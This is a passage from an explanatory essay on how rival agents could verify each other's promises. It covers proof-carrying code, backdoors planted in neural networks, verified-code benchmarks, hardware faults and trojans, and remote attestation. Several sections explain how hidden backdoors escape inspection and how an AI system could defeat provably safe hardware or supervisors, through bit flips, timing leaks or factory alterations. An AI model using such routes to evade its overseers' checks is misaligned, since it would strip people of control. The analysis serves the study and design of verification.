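If Fund 1 changed the program to send the thirteenth instalment to the street cleaners, the statement in the second row would be false, so no valid proof of it could exist. A harmless change can also break the proof. Instalments of $1,000 would also keep the promise, but the old invariant about multiples of 500 allows 9,500, and adding 1,000 to that would exceed 10,000. Fund 1 would need a new invariant about multiples of 1,000. Necula notes that if someone tampers with the code or the proof and the check still succeeds, the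 altered code is safe too.

A proof covers only what the policy requires. Necula's example is a program of fourteen machine instructions that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof establishes that the program reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it stops, it returns a whole number. The policy doesn't require that number to be the correct total, so the proof doesn't establish that it is.

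Rice's theorem doesn't prevent any of this, because the checker only has to decide whether a particular text is a valid proof, which is a mechanical task. It doesn't have to decide whether an arbitrary program behaves as promised. The drawback for honest provers is that Fund 2 will refuse a good program that comes without a proof, but they can usually respond by writing a program that is easier to prove things about.

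*P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of program can greatly affect how hard it is to prove the program correct. One way to find the largest number in a list is to compare the first number with the largest of the rest. The proof that this works follows the same pattern as the program. A shorter program goes through the list and remembers the largest number so far, but proving it correct requires an extra statement about every possible starting value. Li and colleagues had language models plan the program and the proof together, which raised success rates by 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points over the better of two other methods. On one hard task, deleting an item from a kind of search tree, planning both together led to a complete solution in 1,105 lines, while another choice of program led to 6,344 lines and no finished proof.

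### Finite machines

Rice's theorem is about idealized computers with unlimited memory. A real machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible states. If nothing outside affects it, then within 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An inspector could therefore find out whether it stops by watching it for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps.

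Exhaustively checking a computer's behaviour is rarely practical. A machine with only 300 bits of memory, enough to store about 37 characters of text, has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues point out that exhaustively checking one computer would take a much bigger computer, which would itself be unchecked.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that checking one fixed finite system is always possible, but is *PSPACE-hard* in the worst case. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most experts believe that such problems have no fast general solution. A particular system can still be much easier to check than the worst case. The proof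 about Fund 1's payment program would have four short parts even if the program ran on a machine with billions of bits of memory.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that limiting the problem to finite hardware does not make a guarantee possible if it has to cover every finite machine an AI system might run on. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure.

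A program's run can be written as a table with one row for each moment and one column for each memory cell. For any program P, there is a logical formula that a table satisfies only if it correctly records P running until it stops. If P stops, some finite table satisfies the formula. If P never stops, no finite table does, so the formula's negation is true in every finite structure. A procedure that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would therefore eventually identify each program that never stops. Running the programs would identify those that do stop, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, no such procedure exists.

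As with Rice's theorem, the obstacle applies only to a method that works for every statement. People can still prove particular statements about infinitely many machines at once. For example, the proof about Fund 1's program works for any budget that is a multiple of $500 if one number in it is changed.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A powerful AI system may change after an inspection. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. For rules that can turn a safe program into an unsafe one, and that meet some further conditions, no procedure can tell in every case whether the next change will preserve the safety property. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. Having a second AI system supervise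 the first wouldn't help, because the supervisor would need supervision too.

These conclusions are too strong for an agent that is willing to restrict itself. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that a designer can put around any AI model that always finishes. The filter checks each output and replaces any that breaks the rules with a harmless one. The guarantee holds however often the model changes, as long as the filter stays in place. Gumbau Mezquita rightly counts such filters as a loss of generality, because the agent gives up the option of removing its own filter. But two agents making a binding agreement want to give up options of this kind.

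The chain of supervisors can end with a program that checks proofs, because it can be far simpler than the system that found them. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, says that 300 lines of Python are enough for such a checker.

Replacing the filter itself would be harder, because Fund 2 would want a proof that the new filter is as trustworthy as the old one. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a filter that relies on such a system can't fully prove that a successor relying on the same system is trustworthy. The simplest solution is to keep the same filter for the length of the agreement.

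### Which guarantee to give up

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a trilemma facing any inspector. A checker is *sound* if it never approves a bad system, *complete* if it never rejects a good one, and *tractable* if its running time doesn't grow too fast with the size of the system. A checker can have any two of these properties, but not all three.

| What the checker gives up | Example | Risk for Fund 2 |
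|---|---|---|
| Tractability | A solver that works through every case | It may not finish in time |
| Completeness | Proof-carrying code | It may refuse an honest partner |
| Soundness | Tests and benchmark scores | It may accept a cheat |

Agarwal uses a small network with 32 hidden units to illustrate the loss of completeness. A fast, sound method certified the network on up to 49 per cent of the input region where it was supposed to be safe. From 64 per cent upwards, the method was inconclusive.

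One of Agarwal's two arguments for the trilemma is that checking even simple properties of ordinary neural networks is *NP-hard*, so no fast method works in every case unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Agarwal relies on this argument for today's language models because Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to systems with finite precision and a limit on how much text they can read at once.

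The other, statistical argument is that a finite number of tests can't rule out bad behaviour on untested inputs. The proof assumes that the inspector can only run the system. In Agarwal's example, a program outputs 1 if its input is above some threshold, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Tests can't distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06 unless an input falls between them, but anyone who has the source code can read the number. The statistical argument therefore applies to inspectors who can only run tests, and it is a good reason to ask for the code. The trilemma still stands, because the computational argument is enough to support it.

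For two rivals, completeness is usually the least harmful of the three to give up. If Fund 2 refuses Fund 1's program, Fund 1 can submit a clearer one, but Fund 2 may never recover from accepting a program that cheats.

### Backdoors in trained networks

Fund 1's payment program was easy to reason about because somebody wrote it for a purpose. Joey Marcellino objected on the forum LessWrong that a superintelligence's "source code" would probably be a neural network, and that proving things about it might take far too much computation. Someone replied that they doubted superintelligences would still be neural networks late in a period of rapid self-improvement. Nobody knows who is right, but the most capable AI systems today are neural networks.

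Whoever trains a network can also deliberately hide behavior in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The company plants a backdoor, but the network looks normal to anyone without the secret key. Anyone with the key can get whatever decision they want by making tiny changes to an application, such as changing the last digits of the amount.

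"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a trainer can hide a backdoor in any model from efficient inspectors who can only run it. Such inspectors will not find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For certain simple networks, the backdoor stays hidden even from inspectors who have all the weights and the training data. The results rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, roughly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. A superintelligence might conceivably overturn some of these assumptions.

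*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the stronger kind of result to a class of deep networks. Even with unlimited computing power, an inspector can't reliably tell from the weights whether the trainer planted a backdoor. In both honest and backdoored networks of this class, some very different inputs produce almost the same output, but only a trainer who planted a backdoor can find such inputs efficiently.

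*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove such a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the task the network is meant to perform. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds that defence against backdoors with randomly chosen triggers is impossible if the networks are complex enough to contain scrambled programs that nobody can efficiently interpret.

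*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives defenders a more hopeful result when attackers can act only through the labels on training examples. If training can teach a network to recognize the secret trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognize it too. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this, since no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The result would be of little help to Fund 2, because Fund 1 trains its own network and can therefore tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training. Fund 1 also has no reason to give Fund 2 examples of the trigger.

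These results make inspection of a finished network much less useful. If an inspector can't tell clean networks from backdoored ones, any rule that rejects nearly all the backdoored ones must reject nearly all the clean ones too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the trainer could prove it had carried out the training correctly, using random numbers that it couldn't choose alone. Both parties would first have to agree on the training method and the data. Even a flawless proof would show only that Fund 1 used the agreed method and data, not that they produce a network that keeps promises.

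### Turning networks into verified code

Tegmark proposes using a powerful network to discover knowledge and algorithms, then having it write them out as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets a formal specification. People would run only the code, so they would not have to rely on the network. Tegmark compares this to asking an inventor for the plans of a new machine instead of having the inventor operate it. He conjectures that more intelligent networks will be able to express a larger share of what they have learned as code.

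AI systems have quickly become better at writing code with proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models for programs that provably satisfied them. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language in which software fills in much of the proof automatically, 44 per cent in a version of Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the model must write more of the proof itself.

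Bursuc and colleagues also reported that success at a simpler task, completing proofs for existing Dafny programs, had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96 per cent counts every problem that at least one model solved. The best single model solved about 89 per cent.

Results in Lean have since caught up. CLEVER is a set of 161 problems in which a model must turn an English description into a formal specification, write the program, and prove that it works. The best method in the original study completed one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tests newer AI agents and reports success on up to 96.2 per cent of the error-free problems. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 result of 96.8 per cent by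 the company Harmonic on Verina, a similar benchmark.

Larger projects are becoming feasible too. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes coding agents moving a verified C compiler into Lean in six weeks. A verified compiler comes with a proof that its executables do what their source code specifies, so making proofs easier to produce would also help with the translation claim.

All these benchmarks start from a description of what the program should do, so they don't test whether anyone can extract a skill that a network has learned from examples and that may have no precise description, such as recognizing a face. The evidence from games is mixed. The chess program Stockfish was far stronger than any human for years before it began using a neural network in 2020, but Go programs beat the best professionals only after they adopted neural networks.

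An agreement might not require extracting everything. Fund 1's network could keep choosing between climate projects while a small verified program controlled the money and allowed payments only to charities on an agreed list. A backdoor in the network could then influence which charity got the money, but it couldn't send the money to the street cleaners. Melo and colleagues proposed this filter, and they say the main practical difficulty is defining what it should allow.

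### Stating the promise

Writing a correct specification is hard even for small programs. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 official specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Many specifications were too loose, for example because they didn't restrict what the program could do with unusual inputs. The English descriptions of another 13 problems were ambiguous. Bursuc and colleagues also found a handful of specifications that a trivial program could satisfy.

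A flawless proof can show that a program meets a bad specification. Nobody had a reason to leave gaps in CLEVER's specifications, but Fund 1 would have one here, so Fund 2 should write the specification or at least examine it as closely as a contract. The leap-year error that made the behaviour claim false in the earlier example could survive a proof if the specification contained the same mistake.

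Even a careful specification describes only a program's outputs, while Fund 2 cares about their effects. In the payment program, "send 500 to the climate charity" means sending a bank a message that contains an account number. The proof covers the message, but not whether the account belongs to the charity, whether the bank will make the transfer, or whether the charity will spend the money on the climate. Fund 2 can add these to the specification as assumptions, and the proof will then hold if they are true, but reasoning about the program can't establish that they are.

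The number of assumptions a proof needs depends on the promise. Proving that a program will transfer a fixed sum at noon requires a few, about the bank and the clock. If one superintelligence promised never to build weapons that threaten another, a formal version of the promise would need to define a weapon, and a very capable agent might find something just as dangerous that the definition left out. A definition broad enough to prevent this might also forbid most useful technology. To prove that a program would keep such a promise, the agents would also need a model of physics, their surroundings and each other, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

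## Why a proof about a program is not a proof about a machine

Suppose Fund 1 has supplied a correct proof that its payment program will send exactly $10,000 to the climate charity, and both funds have checked the executable. The charity still gets nothing unless a physical machine runs the program. The execution claim is that a machine does run it, and even the meaning of this claim is less obvious than it looks.

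### What it means for an object to run a program

Under a simple definition, an object runs a program if someone can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the two sequences match. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, under this definition, an ordinary rock runs almost any program. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and tries to repair the definition.

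Putnam's argument is about finite-state automata, machines with a fixed list of states and rules for which state follows which. Suppose an automaton alternates between state A and state B, and a rock sits on the ground from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. We can use *a* for all the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and *b* for all those in the other three. If we pair *a* with A and *b* with B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input.

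Putnam argued against the theory that having a mind means running the right program. He claimed that every ordinary physical object runs every program, so the theory would imply that rocks have minds. If he were right, "Fund 1's machine runs this program" would be true of every machine, and Fund 2 would learn nothing from it.

Chalmers replies that Putnam's pairing only describes one run after the fact. An object runs a program only if it would go to state *b* whenever it was in state *a*, however it had got there. The program's rules must also hold for states that never came up. If a cloud had cooled the rock at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state that the pairing doesn't cover. Chalmers says a system with only one possible path is like a wind-up toy, or a videotape of his own life.

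Fund 1 could build something like that videotape and show Fund 2 a box that replays, step by step, a recorded run in which both funds cooperate. Everything Fund 2 saw would match the published program, but the box would replay the same run even if Fund 2 defected. Whether a machine runs a conditional program depends partly on what it would do with inputs it never receives, so watching a single run can't settle the question.

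Chalmers then shows that even this requirement is too weak. A rock containing a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it would still run every automaton that takes no inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to fake, but the definition still allows some odd cases. Suppose one program always outputs zero, while another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs zero either way. Under the definition so far, a machine for the first program also runs the second if it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs.

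To exclude such cases, Chalmers requires that separate parts of a program's state correspond to separate regions of the machine, and that those regions affect each other as the program specifies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a newer test, proposed by Anderson and Piccinini in 2024, in which a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the computation's future as the program state it is paired with. A rock warming in the sun fails this test because its temperature indicates how far the sequence has progressed, while the program state "A" paired with that temperature does not.

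These refinements matter more to theories of mind than to agreements. If two machines would respond identically to every possible input, Fund 2 has little reason to care which program each one runs. But the responses must include everything that leaves the machine, including their timing and any stray radio signals.

Chalmers also mentions the philosopher Tim Maudlin's objection that what a system would have done seems irrelevant to consciousness, because cutting a connection that a computation never uses surely wouldn't change anyone's conscious experience. But what Fund 1's system would have done is highly relevant to Fund 2, because the unused connection might be the one that makes Fund 1's program defect against defectors.

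### Machines that break

Saul Kripke raised a different problem in lectures in 1984, which Burgess (2016) reconstructs from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Every real machine makes occasional errors and eventually breaks down, so no real calculator would give the right product for every pair of numbers. Burgess imagines an operation called "nultiplication", which gives the ordinary product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero for anything larger. If the limit is high enough, no one will ever enter a number above it. The problem is to explain what makes a calculator a multiplier instead of a nultiplier.

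Kripke argues that a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and that the laws of physics don't specify what things are supposed to do. Malfunctioning is therefore not a physical property, so physics alone can't support the claim that a calculator would multiply any two numbers if it never malfunctioned. The same calculator can be a faulty multiplier and a perfect nultiplier. People rarely notice this because they know what a calculator's designers intended, but they couldn't appeal to any such intention if the calculator had fallen from the sky.

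Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a small addition to the standard account of computing avoids the problem. Two funds can also avoid much of it by agreeing to treat Fund 1's published program as the specification. A specification provides "the criteria of correctness and malfunction" (*The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

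A specification provides a standard for judging a machine, but doesn't make the machine meet that standard. Suppose a circuit in Fund 1's processor redirects payments to the street cleaners on 29 February. The processor is faulty when judged against the published program, but works perfectly when judged against a program that includes the redirection. Choosing a different program to judge it by doesn't change the circuit or where the money goes.

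### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer used the gap between programs and machines to argue that nobody could prove a running program correct. He attacked a view he found in the work of Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification. University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* quotes Hoare's statement that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text "by means of purely deductive reasoning".

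Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, called such a guarantee "not even a theoretical possibility". His argument, which Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, also summarizes, runs roughly as follows:

1. Program verification aims to guarantee, by mathematical proof, how a program will perform.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms and idealized machines.
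3. A program that actually runs is part of a physical machine, where it causes things to happen.
4. People can learn how a physical machine behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.
5. So no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.

The article caused an uproar. Ten researchers attacked its first premise in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili et al., 1989), a letter to the journal. They denied that their field had ever promised an absolute guarantee and called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made that promise. He added that he didn't consider verification useless and objected only to pursuing it in the false belief that it could guarantee performance.

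Hoare's position was less extreme than it appears in the famous quotation. In a letter that Barwise printed in 1990, the MIT mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had left the words "in any given environment" out of Hoare's sentence. Hoare had also already named the exception on which Fetzer's argument depends, writing elsewhere that once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware correct, their confidence would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics".

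Other critics accepted that verification is about physical computers but denied that this makes it hopeless. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young wrote that the difference between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is small enough to ignore, and that refusing to connect the two would make physics impossible as well. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, makes a similar point with *E* = *mc*², a mathematical result with dramatic physical consequences. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to stop testing programs.

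These replies refute the claim that proofs are useless, but not the fourth premise. Engineers can apply a theorem about an idealized bridge to a real one only if the real bridge resembles the ideal, which they have to check by measuring it. Barwise uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for treating a mathematical model as the thing it describes. A correct proof that a program works is a proof about a model of a computer, and it applies to the computer only as far as the model fits.

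Barwise was fairly relaxed about how well models of computers fit real machines. He thought these models were better than most in applied mathematics, because people build computers and understand how they work. That reason is much less reassuring for Fund 2, because Fund 1 built the machine and may have supplied most of what Fund 2 knows about it.

### A chip sold as verified

The Viper microprocessor showed how loosely a model and a chip can be connected, even without a rival. Researchers at Britain's Ministry of Defence designed it in the 1980s for aircraft, nuclear plants and other uses where failure could kill people. They kept the design simple so that others could prove things about it. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (Cohn, 1989) describes the proofs Cohn carried out at Cambridge while manufacturers were already marketing Viper as a verified chip.

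Viper's designers described the chip at several levels of detail. The top, most abstract level specified how each instruction should change the chip's memory and registers (its small internal stores). The next broke each instruction into a sequence of events. A more detailed "block model" divided the chip into units, such as the one that does arithmetic. Cohn proved that the second level matched the first, but that proof didn't depend on the chip's arithmetic, because both levels used the same unanalysed symbol for it. The proof that the block model matched the top level was still unfinished. Even the block model left out transistors, electrical effects and timing, and the top level didn't cover what happens when an operator resets the chip.

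Cohn found errors in the two upper levels that did not appear in the manufactured Viper chips, which meant that the chips had been made from a different description than the one used in the proof. She also accidentally swapped the names of two lines while translating a diagram into logic. She then proved plausible results about a different chip from the one in the diagram, and noticed the mistake only late in the work.

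She concluded that "a material device can only be observed and measured; it cannot be verified". A proof relates a specification to a model of the device. The specification may not capture what the designers wanted, and the model may not match what the factory made. More readable specifications and more realistic models reduce these risks, but no proof can remove them, because the designers' intentions and the physical chip are not statements in logic.

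### What the seL4 proof takes for granted

Formal verification has come a long way since Viper. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a computer-checked proof that its code does what its specification says. For some processors, the proof extends to the compiled executable, which takes care of much of the translation claim too. The proof still rests on assumptions about the machine underneath, and the main ones are these:

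- The processor carries out instructions as the formal model of it says, and memory keeps what the kernel writes there.
- A small amount of hand-written machine-level code is correct, including code that manages the processor's caches (its fast temporary memory) and its tables of memory addresses.
- The code that starts the machine leaves it in the right initial state.
- Other devices, such as network cards, can't overwrite the kernel's memory.
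- Nobody has tampered with the hardware.

An ordinary user can accept these assumptions by buying a reputable processor. Fund 2 can't accept them so easily when Fund 1 chose the processor, the network card and the building, because whether the last assumption is true is close to what Fund 2 is trying to find out.

The people who built seL4 still test it. Gerwin Klein, who led the verification work, told Paulson that the tests cover unverified versions of the kernel, code the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether the specification describes what users wanted. Paulson also mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, but only in the parts without proofs. The evidence so far is that proofs work very well on the things they cover, which gives attackers a strong reason to target the things they don't cover.

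Testing the whole machine provides the sort of evidence Fetzer thought people needed, but it doesn't close the gap because it still misses faults that occur only under untested conditions. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### Correct programs on misbehaving chips

A correct program can fail because of the hardware it runs on. A computer's main memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, which leaks away and needs regular refreshing. In 2014 researchers reported that reading the same row of memory many times in quick succession could change the charge in neighbouring rows and flip their bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, allows a program to change data it has no permission to touch, without writing to it.

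A single flipped bit could make Fund 1's payment program stop too early. The program sends $500 at a time and stops when the number `paid` reaches 10,000. After the first payment, `paid` is 500. If the bit worth 16,384 then flips from 0 to 1, `paid` becomes 16,884, which is above 10,000, so the program stops. The charity has received only $500, and Fund 1 still has $9,500 to spend on its streets. The proof is valid, but it assumes that only the program changes `paid`.

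Spectre, an attack that researchers made public in 2018, exploits guesses that processors make to save time. When a program reaches a choice between two paths, the processor often guesses which one it will take and starts work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws away the results, but the discarded work has changed which data are in the cache. Another program can detect the change by timing its reads of those data, and can sometimes work out secrets such as passwords. This matters for agreements because a machine that signs statements about itself needs to keep its signing key secret.

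Memory that suffers from Rowhammer violates its specification, since memory is supposed to keep what a program stores in it. A processor vulnerable to Spectre, however, can follow its instruction manual perfectly. The manual specifies each instruction's results but not how long it takes, and attackers can infer secrets from the timing. A proof that the chip obeys the manual would therefore not have ruled out Spectre. Researchers can add timing to the model, but only after someone realizes that it matters.

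### Chips altered in the factory

Rowhammer and Spectre were unintentional flaws, but in 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed how a factory could plant a flaw on purpose with almost no visible change. Manufacturers make silicon conduct in the right places by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants. Becker's group changed the dopants in a few transistors so that parts of the circuit always gave the same output, without changing the wiring or the number of transistors.

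They applied the method to the design of a random number generator, which computers use to make secret keys. The altered generator's output still looked random and passed standard tests, but someone who knew about the change would have far fewer possibilities to search. If Fund 1's chips had a flaw like this, whoever arranged it could guess keys that both funds believed to be secret.

Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, calls such alterations "nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy". That is probably too pessimistic. In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope can reveal the altered dopants if the inspector strips the chip down to the right layer and knows what contrast to look for. In 2023 researchers in Germany compared microscope images of four chips with design files that colleagues had secretly modified.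 They found every change on the three chips with larger features and missed a few on the fourth, which had the smallest features. However, they were looking for changes in layout, not altered dopants.

Both methods destroy the chip, so Fund 2 can't use them on the chip that will make the payment. It could inspect a sample instead. Suppose Fund 1 delivers 100 supposedly identical chips, and Fund 2 picks 99 at random, takes them apart and keeps the last one for the agreement. If the inspection catches every alteration, Fund 1's best plan is to alter a single chip, and the chance that Fund 2 keeps that one is 1 per cent. But if the inspection can't detect this kind of alteration, Fund 1 can alter all 100 and be sure of success, however many chips Fund 2 inspects.

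Inspectors also have to know what the chip should look like. Images can show that it matches a design, but if Fund 1 hid the harmful circuit in the design, even a perfect match would not reveal it. Fund 2 would need both a proof about the design and evidence that the factory followed it.

Arms-control researchers have long worked on this problem. Confirming that an object is a real nuclear warhead requires an electronic instrument that both the inspectors and the host country trust. The host worries that the instrument will leak secrets about the weapon, and the inspectors worry that it will give a false result. Cankaya writes that thirty years of attempts to build such electronics have failed, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Some researchers now try to avoid the problem with designs in which neither side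 has to trust the other's chips.

This record is good evidence that the problem is hard for governments with human experts, but weaker evidence that it would be hard for superintelligences. The review describes what people have accepted so far and identifies no law of nature that would prevent a solution.

### Proving the processor too

One way to narrow the gap is to extend the proof downwards, from the program through the compiler to the processor. Bevier and Young, two of the critics who answered Fetzer, helped to build an early proof of this kind at the company Computational Logic in the late 1980s. In 2019 Andreas Lööw, Ramana Kumar and colleagues connected a verified compiler for the language CakeML to a verified processor called Silver, and ran the result on a reprogrammable chip.

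In such a system, a single chain of proofs covers a program's source code, its machine instructions and the circuit design that carries them out. Such a chain would have caught the mismatch between Viper's levels, and it comes close to the situation Hoare imagined, in which only the electronics are left to doubt. However, the chain stops at a description of the circuit, written in a chip-design language. Other software turns this description into a physical layout or a chip configuration, and the behavior of the resulting hardware also depends on the physics of the silicon.

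*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes "provably compliant hardware", which would check a proof before every important action and would not act without a valid one. Such a processor would run only programs that come with a proof of safety, and factories, drones and DNA synthesis machines would have similar checks. Tegmark and Omohundro write that, for software, the hardware's limits would be like laws of physics, so an AI system, however intelligent, "can't do what's provably impossible".

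Their case has strengths. Because a proof checker can be small, two rivals could inspect only the one modest chip that guards the money, rather than the vast systems on either side. An agent that couldn't find a flaw in the logic would have to attack the physical device, which may be slower and easier for others to notice.

But "provably impossible" means impossible in the model. Cohn's 1989 argument applies here, because an AI system that flips a bit in the proof checker's memory makes the device behave in a way the model left out, which contradicts no mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A machine open to Spectre might satisfy such a specification while leaking the credentials through its timing. A superintelligence would need to find only one such effect, and it would probably be unusually good at finding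 them.

Tegmark and Omohundro include physical security among the things designers should formally specify. This improves the model, but someone still has to measure the real device to find out whether the model fits it. Their proposal would make it much harder to build a machine that secretly runs something other than the inspected program, though it would not prove claims about the physical hardware.

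### Accidents and sabotage

Engineers can guard effectively against random chip failures by running several chips and comparing their answers. Viper's designers planned for this by making the chip stop as soon as it detected an error, so that other Vipers running alongside it could carry on.

Suppose three machines work out the same payment order, and the bank follows the majority. Each machine independently makes a mistake with probability *p*. The majority can be wrong only if at least two machines are wrong, and the probability of that is:

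3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

If each machine fails once in a million payments, at least two of the three fail together about three times in a trillion. With five machines, the chance that at least three fail is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. Memory chips use the same idea with less duplication, storing a few extra bits that let the computer find and correct a flipped bit. The part that counts the votes can also fail, so designers need to keep it simple or use several copies of it.

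The calculation assumes that the machines fail independently. If Fund 1 supplied all three machines and hid the same circuit in each, all three will redirect the payment on the same day. The chance of a wrong majority then equals the chance that Fund 1 cheated, and adding more of Fund 1's machines won't reduce it. An attacker can also deliberately cause faults in an honest chip. Researchers have since used Rowhammer to flip several bits at once, in combinations that common error-correcting memory doesn't detect.

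Redundancy can help against sabotage if the machines come from parties with opposed interests, for the same reason that double-compiling works best with unrelated compilers. Fund 1 can't put its circuit into a chip that Fund 2 designed and made. But Fund 1 won't want Fund 2's chip to control its money, and with only two machines there is no majority when their outputs differ. The funds could require both machines to approve a payment, which would prevent theft but allow either fund to block the deal.

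The probability of a deliberate fault is also harder to estimate. Fund 2 can estimate how often cosmic rays flip bits by watching many chips for a year, and a long record without errors is strong evidence against accidental faults. That record is only weak evidence against a hidden circuit, because a competent saboteur could design the circuit to activate only on a particular day. Fund 2 therefore has to estimate how much Fund 1 would gain by cheating, how capable Fund 1 is, and how likely the inspection was to find an alteration.

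### Limits of physics and limits of tools

Some of these difficulties would remain for any agent, however advanced. Heat and radiation will always cause some errors, although redundancy can make them as rare as the owner is willing to pay for. Nor do past observations logically guarantee what will happen next. Paulson quotes Bertrand Russell's example of a chicken whose owner feeds it every day until he wrings its neck. Fund 2 faces the same uncertainty about its own computers, and about whether the bank will open tomorrow, so Fetzer's fourth premise gives it no special reason to doubt Fund 1's machine.

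The trouble with inspecting chips looks more like a limit of present tools. A chip contains a finite number of transistors in fixed places, and no known physical law prevents an inspector from examining all of them without damaging the chip. The German results suggest that larger features are already much easier to check. Two cautious agents could therefore run their agreement on crude hardware, with transistors large enough for both to examine and no speculative execution. A program that only moves money or opens a lock doesn't need a fast chip. This would not work for a promise about everything a superintelligence thinks, because its thinking would need an enormous amount of hardware and would be far too slow on crude chips.

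Better tools would help saboteurs as well. An agent that can place individual atoms can hide smaller alterations than any factory can today, and it may know of physical effects the inspector has never considered. Two agents of similar ability might be able to examine each other's hardware quite thoroughly. But if one is far ahead, the weaker one can't be sure it knows everything to look for.

Even a perfect inspection describes a machine only at the moment of inspection. Fund 2 would still have to guard the machine until the payment or find a way for it to send reliable evidence about itself remotely.

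## How a machine can vouch for the program it runs

*Remote attestation* lets a machine send a distant party signed evidence of what software it has loaded. Companies already use it for everyday purposes. Fredrikson's *Lecture Notes on Trusted Computing* gives the example of an employer that wants to check the software on an employee's laptop before giving it access to confidential files. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a bank that refuses to transact with any computer whose condition it can't confirm.

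Fund 2 can't rely on a program's own report of what Fund 1's machine is running, because a program written to deceive can send the same report as the genuine one. Attestation therefore uses code and separate hardware that the program doesn't control. The code records the program's fingerprint before the program starts, and the hardware signs the record.

### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. A small piece of code in read-only memory starts the firmware, which sets up the hardware and starts a loader. The loader starts the operating system, which starts applications such as Fund 1's payment program. In *measured boot*, each stage computes a hash of the next before starting it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. It changes if the data change, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.

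Each stage sends its hash, called a measurement, to a security chip. The usual kind is a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM. The chip contains a register that returns to zero when the machine restarts. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only send a measurement, and the chip then updates the register like this:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Suppose the measurements of the firmware, the loader, the operating system and the payment program are *m*1, *m*2, *m*3 and *m*4.

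| Code now running | What it measures next | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only boot code | Firmware | *r*1 = hash(0, *m*1) |
| Firmware | Loader | *r*2 = hash(*r*1, *m*2) |
| Loader | Operating system | *r*3 = hash(*r*2, *m*3) |
| Operating system | Payment program | *r*4 = hash(*r*3, *m*4) |

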